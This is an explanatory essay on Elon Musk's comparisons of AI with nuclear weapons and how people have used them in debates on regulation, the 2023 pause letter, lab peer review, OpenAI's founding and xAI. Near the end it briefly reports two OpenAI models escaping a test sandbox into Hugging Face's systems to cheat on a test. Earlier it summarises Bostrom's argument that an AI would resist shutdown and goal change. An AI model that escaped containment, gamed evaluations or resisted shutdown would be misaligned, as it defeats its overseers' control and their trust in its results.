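# Elon Musk's "more dangerous than nukes" line and its later use in arguments about AI risk

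## What Musk said in 2014 and 2018, and what the comparison can mean

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, has been one of the best-known people warning that artificial intelligence could end in catastrophe since 2014. His most quoted warning compares AI with nuclear weapons. He first made the comparison on Twitter in August 2014, writing that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In March 2018, at the South by Southwest festival in Austin, Texas, he said that AI is "far more dangerous than nukes". People have since cited the line as a reason to regulate AI, to pause it, to build it before someone less careful does, and to distrust Musk. How much the line can support any of these arguments depends on its exact wording, which both Musk and the press changed over the years.

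Narrow AI is AI built for a limited task, such as driving a car. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

### The 2014 post

In a three-sentence post, Musk called *Superintelligence*, a new book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, worth reading and added, "We need to be super careful with AI. Potentially more dangerous than nukes." Copies of the post in news stories are dated 3 August 2014, but Scripps News' *Why Elon Musk Is Comparing Artificial Intelligence To Nukes* and Entrepreneur's *Artificial Intelligence Has Elon Musk Deeply Concerned* both give the day as Saturday, probably because it was still 2 August in the United States. The Entrepreneur article adds that Musk had just been praising the film *Guardians of the Galaxy*.

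Musk then wrote in a companion post, "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence," and added that this was, unfortunately, "increasingly probable". A boot loader is a small program that starts a computer's operating system and is then no longer needed. In Musk's metaphor, humanity is the boot loader and superintelligence is the operating system. The post does not mention nuclear weapons.

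Musk had already voiced the worry that June, with the same hedge, in a CNBC interview that IBTimes' *Elon Musk* quotes. He said he had invested in two AI companies, DeepMind and Vicarious, to keep an eye on the field, and that there was "potentially a dangerous outcome there".

Bostrom's book, which came out in Britain a month before the post, argues that nobody knows when machines will reach human-level intelligence, but that superintelligence will probably follow quickly once they do. It also argues that high intelligence does not bring humane goals with it. Pasick's *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* quotes Bostrom on a machine that puts "final value on nothing but calculating the decimals of pi". Almost any such goal would give a machine reasons to stay switched on, keep its goal unchanged and gather resources, and a superintelligence would be very good at doing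 so. Bostrom concludes that people would have to work out how to control a superintelligence, or how to give it goals compatible with human survival, before the first one existed. The argument does not assume that the machine is malicious. Daniel Dewey, then a researcher at Bostrom's institute, compared the position of humans to that of an ant colony on a building site.

IBTimes described Bostrom's book as one that "involves a robot uprising", which gave readers a poor idea of what Musk was recommending. The description also hid an oddity in Musk's comparison, which is that a warhead does nothing until a person fires it, while the danger Bostrom describes comes from a system that pursues its own aims.

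Twitter users shared and liked the post thousands of times, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk*. Several news outlets changed its wording. RT's *Elon Musk* (2014) appeared on 4 August under a headline that AI "will be 'more dangerous than nukes'". The Independent made it a plain statement in the present tense in its headline, *Elon Musk says artificial intelligence is 'more dangerous than nukes'*. Digital Trends kept "potentially" but dropped "super" from "super careful".

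Musk used the phrase "increasingly probable" only in the companion post, where he wrote that humanity was looking more and more like a mere preliminary to superintelligence. In the other post, which Raw Story quotes separately, he wrote that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons, but not that this was becoming more likely.

RT and the Independent did quote the nuclear line correctly below the headline, including the hedge. Others kept the hedge in their headlines too. The Monitor and IBTimes both used "potentially", and Pasick's title has "could be".

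### The North Korea post of 2017

In his next well-known warning, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in October 2014, Musk guessed that AI was "probably" humanity's biggest existential threat, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Tesla boss Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence development is 'summoning the demon'*. The warning did not mention nuclear weapons, so it ranks AI above nuclear war only by implication.

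He came closer to an explicit comparison in August 2017. North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un, had threatened a missile strike on the US island of Guam, and on 11 August (the post is stamped 12 August) Musk told his followers that they should be concerned about AI safety: "Vastly more risk than North Korea." Segarra (2017), in *Elon Musk*, reads the post as a reference to the Guam threat. Sulleyman (2017), in *People are far more likely to be killed by artificial intelligence*, links it to another event. A program from OpenAI, the AI laboratory that Musk had helped to found, had just beaten leading players at the video game Dota 2. Musk attached a picture of a poster with the slogan "In the end the machines will win", which Sulleyman notes was really about gambling.

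The 2017 post falls between the 2014 and 2018 statements in strength. It drops the 2014 hedge and adds "vastly", but it compares AI with one state that has a small arsenal, while the 2014 post compared AI with nuclear weapons in general. A person could accept the 2017 claim and still think a war between the United States and Russia is the greater danger.

Reporters reworded this post too. Sulleyman's headline says people are "far more likely to be killed" by AI than by nuclear war with North Korea, which turns a remark about risk into one about likelihood. Six years later, *Elon Musk once said ‘with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon.’* (Pastis, 2023) paraphrased the post as a comparison with a North Korean hydrogen bomb test, though Musk had mentioned no test. According to Sulleyman, some Twitter users raised a better point at the time, that nuclear war might wipe out humanity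 before AI could. Any comparison of risks covers some period, and Musk had not specified one.

### The 2018 version

In a post on 27 February, two weeks before the festival, Musk drew a distinction on which the 2018 version depends. Retorting to the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker, he separated "functional/narrow AI (eg. car)" from general AI, which would have far more computing power and "an open-ended utility function". A utility function is how a system ranks outcomes, and an open-ended one would not be limited to a single job. Morris (2018), in *Elon Musk Blasts Harvard’s Steven Pinker Over Comments Dismissing the Threat*, describes general AI as a system able to replicate all human decision making. Superintelligence would go further and surpass humans.

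The festival session on 11 March 2018 was a late addition to the programme, an hour of questions and answers with Jonathan Nolan, co-creator of the television series *Westworld*. According to MedCity News' *Elon Musk*, an audience member asked how Musk's concern about AI differed from the views of other experts. Musk answered that self-described experts overrate their own intelligence and dislike the thought of a cleverer machine. AI "scares the hell out of me", he said, adding that it was improving exponentially. His main example was AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program for the board game Go, which went from losing to reasonably good players to beating champions within six to nine months. A successor that learned by playing itself then beat AlphaGo 100 games to 0.

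Musk then turned to superintelligence, which he called the biggest and most pressing existential crisis, and to the need for a public body to oversee AI. He used the nuclear comparison to support that demand. According to Spaceship's *Elon Musk transcript* (2018), an edited record of the session, he said the danger of AI was greater than that of nuclear warheads "by a lot". He added that nobody would suggest letting anyone who wanted to build warheads do so: "That would be insane." His next sentence made the headlines: "Mark my words AI is far more dangerous than nukes."

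Musk no longer said "potentially", but he limited the claim in another way at the same session, and many reports left the limit out. Syrmopoulos, in *Elon Musk Warns 'AI Is Far More Dangerous Than Nukes'*, quotes him as saying, "Narrow AI is not a species-level risk." Musk said narrow AI would bring dislocation, lost jobs and better weapons, but the species-level risk was "digital super-intelligence". Torque News paraphrases the passage the same way. Spaceship and MedCity News omit it, so in their reports his "nukes" line appears to cover every kind of AI, including the software in a Tesla, rather than a technology that nobody had built in 2018. Musk also left open whether anybody should build superintelligence. Seats2meet quotes him as saying that if humanity "collectively decides" that it is the right move, humanity should proceed "very, very carefully".

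Musk's evidence also leaves a gap between narrow and general AI. AlphaGo is narrow AI, and Morris uses it as an example of the category, but the danger Musk described comes from general AI. Fast progress at Go may be some reason to expect fast progress elsewhere, but Musk did not explain at the festival how narrow AI would lead to general AI.

As in 2014, the wording shifted in the retelling. Some of the variation is harmless. Where Spaceship has "anyone" building warheads, Rawlins (2018), in *Musk says interplanetary colonisation vital*, has "people", and Syrmopoulos has "the world". Other changes alter the claim:

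- Lepitak (2018), in *Elon Musk says AI threat greater than nuclear warheads*, has Musk calling the absence of regulation insane. In the transcript, what would be insane is letting anyone build a warhead.
- Tracy (2018), in *Elon Musk offers a dire warning about AI at SXSW*, replaced the weapons with "nuclear warfare". The danger of a weapon includes the good chance that nobody ever uses it. A war is the harm itself.
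- Spaceship's editing runs the nuclear line straight into a remark about a coming dark age, as though AI would cause it. Rawlins and Syrmopoulos both connect the dark age to a third world war, which Musk was discussing as a reason to settle Mars.

### Three readings of "more dangerous"

Even if the claim is about superintelligence and uses Musk's words, it can mean at least three different things.

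The comparison may mean that the worst outcome of superintelligence would be worse than the worst outcome of nuclear weapons. A nuclear war might kill billions but leave survivors to rebuild, while a superintelligence with the wrong goals might kill everyone. On this reading, the claim can be true even if an AI catastrophe is very unlikely.

The comparison may instead be a claim about expected harm, which is the sum of each possible outcome's harm multiplied by its probability. The two readings can rank the same technologies differently. In an invented example, one technology has a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people alive, a second has a 10% chance of killing 1 billion, and both are otherwise harmless.

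- First technology: 0.01 × 8 billion = 80 million expected deaths.
- Second technology: 0.10 × 1 billion = 100 million expected deaths.

The first technology has the more harmful worst case and the second has the greater expected harm, so each is "more dangerous" in one sense. A small change in the estimates can reverse the ranking by expected harm. If the first probability rises from 1% to 1.25%, the expected harms are equal, and if it rises any further, the first technology is worse on both counts. Extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing, and anyone who counts that loss, as people who work on existential risk often do, will rate the first technology as far worse even at 1%.

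The remaining reading is about control over who may build the technology. States guard warheads and the materials for them, while in 2018 any company with enough talent and computers could work towards more powerful AI. Von Aue's *Elon Musk Believes AI To Be Far More Dangerous Than Nukes* stresses the part of the festival remarks about how not just anyone can build a nuclear weapon, and the same should hold for AI. Weak control alone does not make a technology more dangerous, since anyone can buy a kitchen knife, but when the possible harm is already large, it raises the chance that somebody careless or malicious will cause that harm.

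The 2014 post best fits the worst-case reading. "Potentially" refers to what AI could do, and the book Musk was recommending is about losing control of a superintelligence. The 2017 post leans towards expected harm, because "risk" usually covers likelihood as well as severity. The 2018 version combines different readings. "Species-level" is worst-case language, the remark about letting anyone build warheads is about control, and the unhedged "far more dangerous" sounds most like a claim about expected harm.

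Only that last claim needs probabilities, and Musk gave none for an AI catastrophe or a nuclear war in either the 2014 post or the 2018 version. The closest he came to a quantity was "by a lot", which could as easily describe a difference in deaths, such as 8 billion versus 1 billion, as a difference in probability.

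## The comparison as a case for regulation and pauses

Musk called for an AI regulator before he used nuclear weapons to argue for one. Fortune (2017) reported that in July 2017 he said a company cannot slow down alone, because its shareholders will ask why a competitor is moving faster. Regulators would have to tell "all the teams in the game" to pause and make sure their work was safe. The following month he denied that he wanted to stop AI development, and said he expected it to bring great benefits. In those remarks, which Fortune (2017) printed in full, he wanted the government to first gain "insight", meaning enough knowledge to understand what was going on, and then decide on rules. This argument rests on competition and public safety, and it would also apply to a technology far less dangerous than nuclear weapons.

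### The 2018 argument in steps

At South by Southwest Musk gave the same demand a nuclear premise. He told the audience that he did not normally favour regulation, according to IBTimes India, but that AI was a very serious danger to the public and needed a public body with "insight and oversight". His argument runs:

1. Nobody should be free to build nuclear warheads at will.
2. AI is far more dangerous than nuclear warheads.
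3. Anything more dangerous than a warhead should be under some public control.
4. So a public body should have insight into AI development and oversight of it.

Musk did not state the third step. IBTimes India also quotes him as asking why there was no regulatory oversight and adding, "It's insane," so Lepitak's report of that remark was probably accurate, even though Spaceship's edited record leaves it out.

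Hardly anyone wants a free market in nuclear weapons, so if AI is more dangerous, as Musk claimed, there is a case for regulating it too. Because he limited the claim to superintelligence, it gave regulators a reason to supervise only the companies working towards superintelligence, provided that someone could identify them.

Musk's conclusion is also much milder than his example. States forbid private citizens to make warheads, even under supervision. Taken literally, the example would support a ban, but Musk asked only for a body to monitor AI and set rules. That makes his conclusion easier to accept, but the nuclear comparison then adds little support for it. Governments already supervise food, drugs and aircraft, and the case for doing so doesn't depend on their being more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

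### Counting uranium and counting chips

A more practical problem with moving from danger to control is that states control warheads partly because it is feasible. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are scarce and take large plants to make, and inspectors can weigh what those plants produce. A warhead also has no civilian use, so banning private ones sacrifices very little.

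A trained AI model is a file that can be copied. Akhil (2023) recalls in *Pause Giant AI Experiments!*, a newsletter of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, that Meta's language model LLaMA leaked onto a file-sharing network within days of its release. People with some technical skill could then run it on their own computers. The same file can help a chemist, a schoolchild and a fraudster, so a rule that kept it from all of them would also prevent many good uses.

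A regulator could instead track computing hardware. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) argues that the total computation used to train a model is a good proxy for how powerful it will be. A rule could therefore apply to training runs above some threshold, and in 2023 very few companies could reach a high one. A small number of manufacturers make the advanced chips, and the data centres that hold them are large and use a lot of electricity.

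Anyone who has watched a model leak would probably object that counting chips does not address copying. Running a finished model takes far less computing power than training it, and nobody can recall a leaked copy. Better training methods also reduce the computation needed for a given ability, so a regulator would have to keep lowering the threshold, and each cut would bring in more companies with harmless purposes. Counting chips can support a licence for the largest training runs, but it cannot secure a finished model the way a guarded vault secures plutonium.

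Nuclear power is probably a closer parallel to AI than nuclear warheads are. Uranium fuel is useful, but the plants that enrich it can also make material for bombs. States have mostly responded by licensing the plants and letting inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check the material. Musk could have used that example to argue for licensing and inspection, roughly what he was asking for.

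### The pause letter

The pause letter, published by the Future of Life Institute as *Pause Giant AI Experiments* on 22 March 2023, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. This pause, a more drastic measure than a regulator, was to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, the letter asked governments to impose a moratorium.

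The signatories' main reason for the pause was a race between laboratories to build systems that nobody, including their makers, could "understand, predict, or reliably control". They asked whether society should let machines flood it with propaganda, automate even fulfilling jobs, or risk losing control of civilisation, and said unelected technology executives should not make these decisions. They wanted developers and outside experts to write shared safety rules during the pause, and also called for new regulators and the tracking of large pools of computing power.

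Musk signed the letter as chief executive of SpaceX, Tesla and Twitter but did not write it. According to the institute's FAQs, its staff wrote it in consultation with AI experts, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the other signatories learned of it only when asked to sign. By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures.

The letter's argument does not mention nuclear weapons. The closest reference is the job title of one signatory, Rachel Bronson, who was president of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The letter's precedents for holding back a technology are human cloning, changes to the human germline, gain-of-function research (experiments that can make a pathogen more dangerous) and eugenics. The FAQs add the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists agreed on safety rules for recombinant DNA after halting some of their experiments.

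These are cases of restraint, and the atomic bomb is a poor example of restraint. Akhil's newsletter, sent nine days after the letter, did draw a nuclear parallel in a separate item. In the summer of 1945, Manhattan Project physicists urged the United States not to use the bomb to force Japan's surrender, warned of an arms race, and suggested alternatives such as a demonstration on an uninhabited island. The government bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki anyway. Akhil used the episode to ask how likely AI laboratories were to pause under commercial and geopolitical pressure, a separate question from whether AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

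The letter became linked to the nuclear comparison through Musk. In April 2023 he tweeted that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, was "significantly higher risk than nuclear weapons, in my opinion". D'Cruze (2023), in *'AI is significantly higher risk than nuclear weapons'*, reported the tweet and then described the letter as a petition to halt the development of GPT-5. The letter does not name GPT-5, and a reader of the article could easily mistake Musk's opinion for one of the letter's arguments.

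In May, however, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority "alongside" risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Meyer (2023) noted that its signatories included many leading figures who had not signed the March letter. They could sign this statement without endorsing Musk's ranking of AI above nuclear weapons.

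### Why no pause followed

Musk had not expected the request to succeed. "I didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause," he said in Paris that June, explaining that he had wanted to put his view on record. Mollman (2023), in *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause*, sets the remark beside several objections:

- Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer who had left Google to warn about the technology, said the research would simply happen in China.
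- Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, called it a collective action problem, in which no company gains by stopping unless the others stop too.
- Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, called the pause "not plausibly implementable" and thought debates about extinction an absurd use of time.

Pichai's objection is good against a voluntary pause but weak against a compulsory one, because if every company has to stop, none loses ground to a domestic rival. Musk had argued this in 2017, and it is why the letter provided for a moratorium. Hinton's objection is harder to answer, since an American regulator has no authority in China. The institute replied in its FAQs that six months was too short for anyone to catch up, and that nobody wins by building a system they cannot control. The first point may be right, but it gets weaker the longer the pause lasts. The second persuades only governments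 that already believe the system would be uncontrollable.

By September 2023, Max Tegmark, the physicist who organised the letter, blamed a "race to the bottom" between companies for the lack of a pause, though he told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected them to stop. A year after the letter, the institute's newsletter was titled *A pause didn't happen. So what did?* It reported the European Parliament's approval of the EU's AI Act. The letter may have made politicians more receptive to the law, but the European Commission had proposed it in 2021.

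In September 2025 the institute went further and called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. But reviewers for the institute found in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped their own earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

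### "Civilizational destruction": the Carlson interview

Three weeks after the letter, on 13 April 2023, Musk recorded an interview with Tucker Carlson, then a Fox News host. It produced his other much-quoted phrase of that spring. Duffy and Maruf, in *Elon Musk warns AI could cause ‘civilization destruction’*, quote him as calling AI more dangerous than "mismanaged aircraft design or production maintenance or bad car production". The reason was that AI has the potential to destroy civilisation, "however small one may regard that probability", and Musk called the probability non-trivial. (CNN has "civilization destruction" and Fox "civilizational destruction".)

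Musk's comparison in this passage is with aircraft and cars. The nuclear comparison came from Carlson. Fox News' *Elon Musk sits down exclusively with Tucker Carlson* records him describing Musk's position on another Fox programme with the words "This is as dangerous as nuclear weapons." That is a weaker claim than Musk's own in 2018.

Aircraft and cars are a better comparison for regulation than nuclear weapons. Governments let companies build both but require them to follow safety rules, and Musk wanted much the same for AI. National Review quotes him pointing to the agencies that regulate food, drugs and air traffic. His proposed agency would begin with a group that seeks insight into AI, then ask the industry for its opinion before proposing rules, the same order he had set out in 2017.

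Musk also gave a reason for regulating AI early that does not apply to cars. If regulation comes only after something terrible has happened, he said, "it may be too late", because the AI may be in control by then. Safety officials can study a plane crash and change the rules for the next aircraft, but they could not do this after an AI accident that took away their power to make rules. This argument holds whether or not AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons, as long as there is a real chance of an irreversible disaster. Officials would have to write rules for a failure they have never seen, and Musk's proposal to start slowly, with "insight", is meant to address that.

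In the second part of the interview, Musk was asked about destroying server farms if AI escaped human control, and he said the government could just cut their power. *Elon Musk warns of AI's impact on elections, calls for US oversight* (Halon, 2023) quotes him as wanting "some kind of hardware off switch" in case software commands stopped working. He admitted he had no precise answer. Such a switch would work on a data centre but, as already described, would not stop copies running elsewhere.

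### Peer review by rivals in July 2026

In November 2023, Musk still supported outside oversight of AI. He told the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, that regulation would be annoying but that "having a referee is a good thing" (Seal, 2023, *Elon Musk says AI regulation ‘will be annoying’*). By July 2026, he wanted AI companies to do most of the oversight themselves.

In an interview with The Economist, Musk proposed that the leading AI companies hold a call every few weeks about safety and security. They would also give each other a week or two of early access to new models, so that "competitors can keep each other honest". The government would step in only if a company failed to address a reported problem. *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Musk doubted an official without deep technical knowledge could judge whether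 a model should be released. He wanted the system to start immediately and thought even six months was a long delay.

The July proposal is a large change from 2018, when Musk treated private control of something worse than a warhead as absurd. Nobody would propose that warhead makers inspect each other and call the government if they disagree. He could reply that an agency takes years to set up and that rivals have the knowledge now. But his earlier plan addressed officials' ignorance by giving a public body insight into AI before it made rules, while the July proposal leaves that insight with the companies.

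Rivals have a reason to look for faults in each other's models, but a company may also have reasons to exaggerate those faults, or to go easy on a competitor that will soon be reviewing its own. Musk's company, xAI, had stayed out of the Frontier Model Forum, through which six large companies share information about threats, and even those members did not show each other unreleased models. Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, were fighting in court at the time, though Musk said they could set their differences aside.

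A review just before release can also come too late, because a model can do harm while its maker is still testing it. In the week the interview appeared, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on an internal test.

### "Dario is right" and "Twelve years ago"

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay calling on the industry to slow the growth of AI's abilities so that safety work could catch up. According to Grech's *Dario Is Right* (2026), he wanted outside evaluators with employee-level access inside the leading laboratories, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and eventually a global agreement that included China. Altman publicly agreed within hours. Musk wrote, "Dario is right," which Bates (2026)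 used as a headline.

It is unclear from Musk's three words how much of the plan he accepted. If he accepted all of it, he had moved back towards independent oversight, because Amodei's evaluators would not be competitors. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also raised the objection Hinton had made in 2023. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quoted him as saying "We can't pause" because China would not.

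Musk then replied to the 2014 post itself with the words "Twelve years ago", according to RIA Novosti's *Илон Маск заявил, что ИИ может быть опаснее ядерного оружия* (2026). RIA Novosti, a Russian state news agency, treated the hedge much as Western outlets had in 2014, quoting "potentially" in the article but dropping it from the headline. The Colombian magazine Semana also reported that Musk had revived a twelve-year-old post. But the words in its *Elon Musk vuelve a alertar sobre la inteligencia artificial* (2026) are those of the April 2023 tweet about AGI, so the magazine either confused two posts or misdated one. Exactly how Musk revived the post is therefore less certain than his "Dario is right" remark.

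If RIA Novosti is right, Musk was pointing out that he had been early. He was, but that doesn't make his warning correct. In the 2014 post, he asked people to be "super careful" but did not mention regulators or a slowdown.

A few days later Musk reportedly raised a different concern about nuclear weapons. *马斯克发警告* (2026), a user-uploaded article on the Chinese news portal ifeng, reports him saying on 15 September that it would be terrible if AI could control military systems and launch nuclear missiles. When somebody objected that those systems are not connected to the internet, he answered that they still get software updates from time to time. The sourcing is thin, and the claim differs from his earlier comparison, which ranked AI and nuclear weapons as separate dangers, because here the danger is that AI could launch the weapons. Someone who thinks nuclear weapons are the greater danger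 could share this worry, and the remedy would be to keep AI away from launch systems, which requires no pause in training.

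## The comparison as a case for building AI first: OpenAI and xAI

Musk's fear of AI led him to ask for a regulator, and it also led him to help found one AI company and launch another. The build-first argument connects the fear to the companies:

1. Somebody will build superintelligence, whatever any one developer decides.
2. Who builds it first affects how it turns out for humanity.
3. A developer who takes the danger seriously would do better than whoever would otherwise get there first.
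4. So that developer should try to build it first.

The nuclear comparison strengthens the case for building AI first, because a safer builder matters more when the possible disaster is worse. But it is not evidence that superintelligence is inevitable, or that Musk would build it more safely than anyone else. The argument also omits the risk that a new competitor will make everyone hurry.

### Larry Page and a "Manhattan Project for AI"

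Musk traces OpenAI to a quarrel with Google's co-founder, Larry Page, though this account is his alone. He testified in April 2026 that Page had predicted at a meeting in 2015 that AI would bring utopia. When Musk worried about the risks, he said, Page called him a speciesist, meaning someone who favours humans over the digital life forms of the future. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, quotes Musk telling the court that this insult is "the reason OpenAI exists". According to Fortune (2023), Musk said in 2023 that the friendship had finally broken over OpenAI, above all over its recruitment of the researcher Ilya Sutskever.

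Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, started the 2015 email exchange. He wrote to Musk on 25 May that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether Y Combinator should start "a Manhattan Project for AI". Musk replied two hours later, "Probably worth a conversation." *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes the exchange, and Tech Emails, an online collection, lists Altman's message among the exhibits in the 2026 trial.

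Altman made most of the build-first argument in his message, but said little about why the new group would be safer than Google, except that the technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. In June he added that safety should be "a first-class requirement" and that five people, including Musk and himself, would decide how to use the technology in doubtful cases. He also suggested delaying a planned letter on regulation until the project was under way. Musk replied, "Agree on all."

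The original Manhattan Project, whose name Altman borrowed, began because physicists feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. Awkwardly for the comparison, it continued after Allied investigators found in late 1944 that Germany was far from building one.

### Openness and the Model T bomb

OpenAI's founders at first said that everyone should control powerful AI. In his December 2015 draft of the launch announcement, Musk promised to spread AI technology "as broadly as possible". When the journalist Steven Levy interviewed him and Altman together, Musk said that many AIs were probably better than a few. Levy asked what would happen if a villain used OpenAI's work. Altman replied that most humans are good and together restrain the bad ones, and that many AIs would do the same.

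Sharing AI widely was an answer to the danger of monopoly, but it fits badly with the nuclear comparison. Few people would hand out bomb designs in the hope that the decent owners would restrain the others. The blogger Scott Alexander made this point within a week of OpenAI's launch, in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). He imagined idealists in the 1920s who fear that one country will monopolise the atomic bomb, so they invent one that anyone can make from Model T car parts and post the instructions to every household. If the maker gets any detail wrong, the bomb destroys a hemisphere, and the world is gone within a week.

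Alexander then quoted Musk's 2014 post and agreed with it, concluding that "AI probably shouldn't be open source any more than nukes should". He based his argument on an imagined race between two scientists. Dr. Good will test a superintelligence until he is sure of it, while Dr. Amoral just wants to finish first. Because skipping the tests is quicker, Dr. Good needs a head start, which he would lose by publishing his results.

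The argument is strongest if AI goes from modest to superhuman abilities within weeks, which Alexander called a hard takeoff. In a slow takeoff, many developers would have similar systems and time to correct them, and Altman's balance of power might work. As evidence that a hard takeoff is possible, Alexander pointed out that evolution took some twenty million years to get from horned cows to hominids with spears, but their descendants had nuclear weapons a few tens of thousands of years later. Much of that later progress came from accumulated knowledge rather than better brains, so it is weak evidence for a sudden jump in intelligence.

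Bill Hibbard, an advocate of open AI, answered Alexander in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). He expected the first human-level AI to need large computing resources. If so, most careless people could not build it even with the plans, unlike a bomb made of car parts. But companies and governments could, and some of them may be careless too.

The worry about monopoly was also reasonable. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, reported disagreement among AI safety researchers and called the fear of concentrating such power justified. Alexander thought a monopoly was the lesser evil, noting that the United States mostly did not press its advantage when it was the only country with the bomb. This is weak evidence because it covers only one country over a few years.

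Nick Bostrom, whose book Musk had recommended in the 2014 post, came to a more qualified view than Alexander's. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, he argues that sharing safety techniques and goals is plausibly good, but that sharing source code, scientific results and perhaps information about capabilities could make the race closer, until a developer can no longer win while using any safety method that takes extra time or reduces performance. He adds that openness may also keep a small group from monopolising the benefits.

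OpenAI's founders privately accepted much of the objection within weeks. On 2 January 2016 Musk received an email from a sender whose name is now redacted, warning that open-sourcing AI might increase the danger and linking to Alexander's essay. He forwarded it to his co-founders. Sutskever replied that if a hard takeoff was coming and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help "someone unscrupulous" with enough hardware. As they got closer to building AI, he wrote, it would "make sense to start being less open". He said the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that sharing everything was good for recruitment for the time being. Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

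They partly disclosed the reservation. In March Greg Brockman, another co-founder, drafted a reply to the magazine Wired saying it might be better not to share "a potentially dangerous technology" immediately, and Musk approved it. Before the launch, Altman had proposed a bylaw requiring the board to approve the release of anything that might endanger humanity. Musk complained in 2023, according to Fortune, that OpenAI "was created as an open source", but he had agreed seven years earlier that the openness would probably not last. OpenAI (2024) published the "Yup" email to make that point against him.

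### What one more competitor costs

Some people who shared Musk's fear had another objection, which would have applied even if OpenAI had published less. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, an essay from the online community around AI risk, argues that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had a comfortable lead before OpenAI existed and could have taken the time to check its work, and that a credible rival left it less time to do so. Each team would trust itself more than the other, see the other rushing, and skip precautions to finish first.

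An invented example shows how much depends on this. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% if a careless laboratory builds superintelligence first and 10% if a careful one does. The careless laboratory is alone and certain to succeed, so the risk is 20%. If a careful rival joins and has an even chance of winning, the risk falls:

0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 20% = 15%.

But if the race makes both laboratories cut corners, and this adds six percentage points to the risk from each, joining has made things worse:

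0.5 × 16% + 0.5 × 26% = 21%.

In general, joining the race helps only if the rival's chance of winning, multiplied by its safety advantage, is greater than the risk the race adds. In this example, the break-even point is five percentage points of added risk. Nobody knows the real numbers, but the build-first argument is incomplete without some estimate of that added risk.

Musk's emails suggest that he thought more about losing. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that a victory for its "one mind to rule the world philosophy" would be really bad news. He guessed that its chance of creating a "deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years, and added that it is far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them. That is sensible advice for a car company, but for someone who thinks the race itself is dangerous, overestimating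 a rival is a serious mistake because it can start a race that was not yet happening.

Competition also strained the nonprofit structure that was supposed to make OpenAI safer. According to OpenAI, the founders had realised by early 2017 that they would need billions of dollars a year, far more than they expected a nonprofit to raise. They discussed a for-profit arm, and Musk wanted a majority stake, initial control of the board and to be chief executive. Under the proposal, he would appoint four directors, and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would appoint one each. His co-founders told him that they shared his fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship". OpenAI says they turned Musk down because no individual should have absolute control. Musk has since testified that new investors would soon have diluted his majority.

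Musk left OpenAI in late February 2018. According to OpenAI, he said that its chance of success was zero and that he would build a competing AGI inside Tesla. Two weeks later, he told an audience in Austin that AI was far more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

### xAI and the truth-seeking AI

Musk announced xAI in July 2023, less than four months after the pause letter. In April, he had told Tucker Carlson that he planned to build "TruthGPT", an AI that would seek the truth as far as possible and try to understand the universe. He said such an AI would be unlikely to wipe out humans because they are an interesting part of the universe. xAI's declared goal was to "understand the true nature of the universe". Pastis notes that the company's website listed Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, as an adviser.

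In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Musk explained why he thinks this goal is safe. He argued that an AI that wants to understand the universe must care about the truth, because a deluded mind cannot discover new physics. It must also be curious about everything, including people. He called Mars "a bunch of rocks" and said Earth is much more interesting, so the AI would rather see how humanity develops than eliminate it. Musk also warned that forcing an AI to say things it does not believe could make it "go insane". His example was HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which has orders to take the astronauts to a monolith without letting them know what it is. As Musk tells it, HAL concludes that it must deliver them dead.

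Patel objected that Soviet and Nazi scientists had been rigorous about physics while serving terrible governments. Musk answered that people stuck in such a system do their physics within it. But this supports Patel's point, since it means a mind can be rigorous about physics without caring whether its work is used to harm people.

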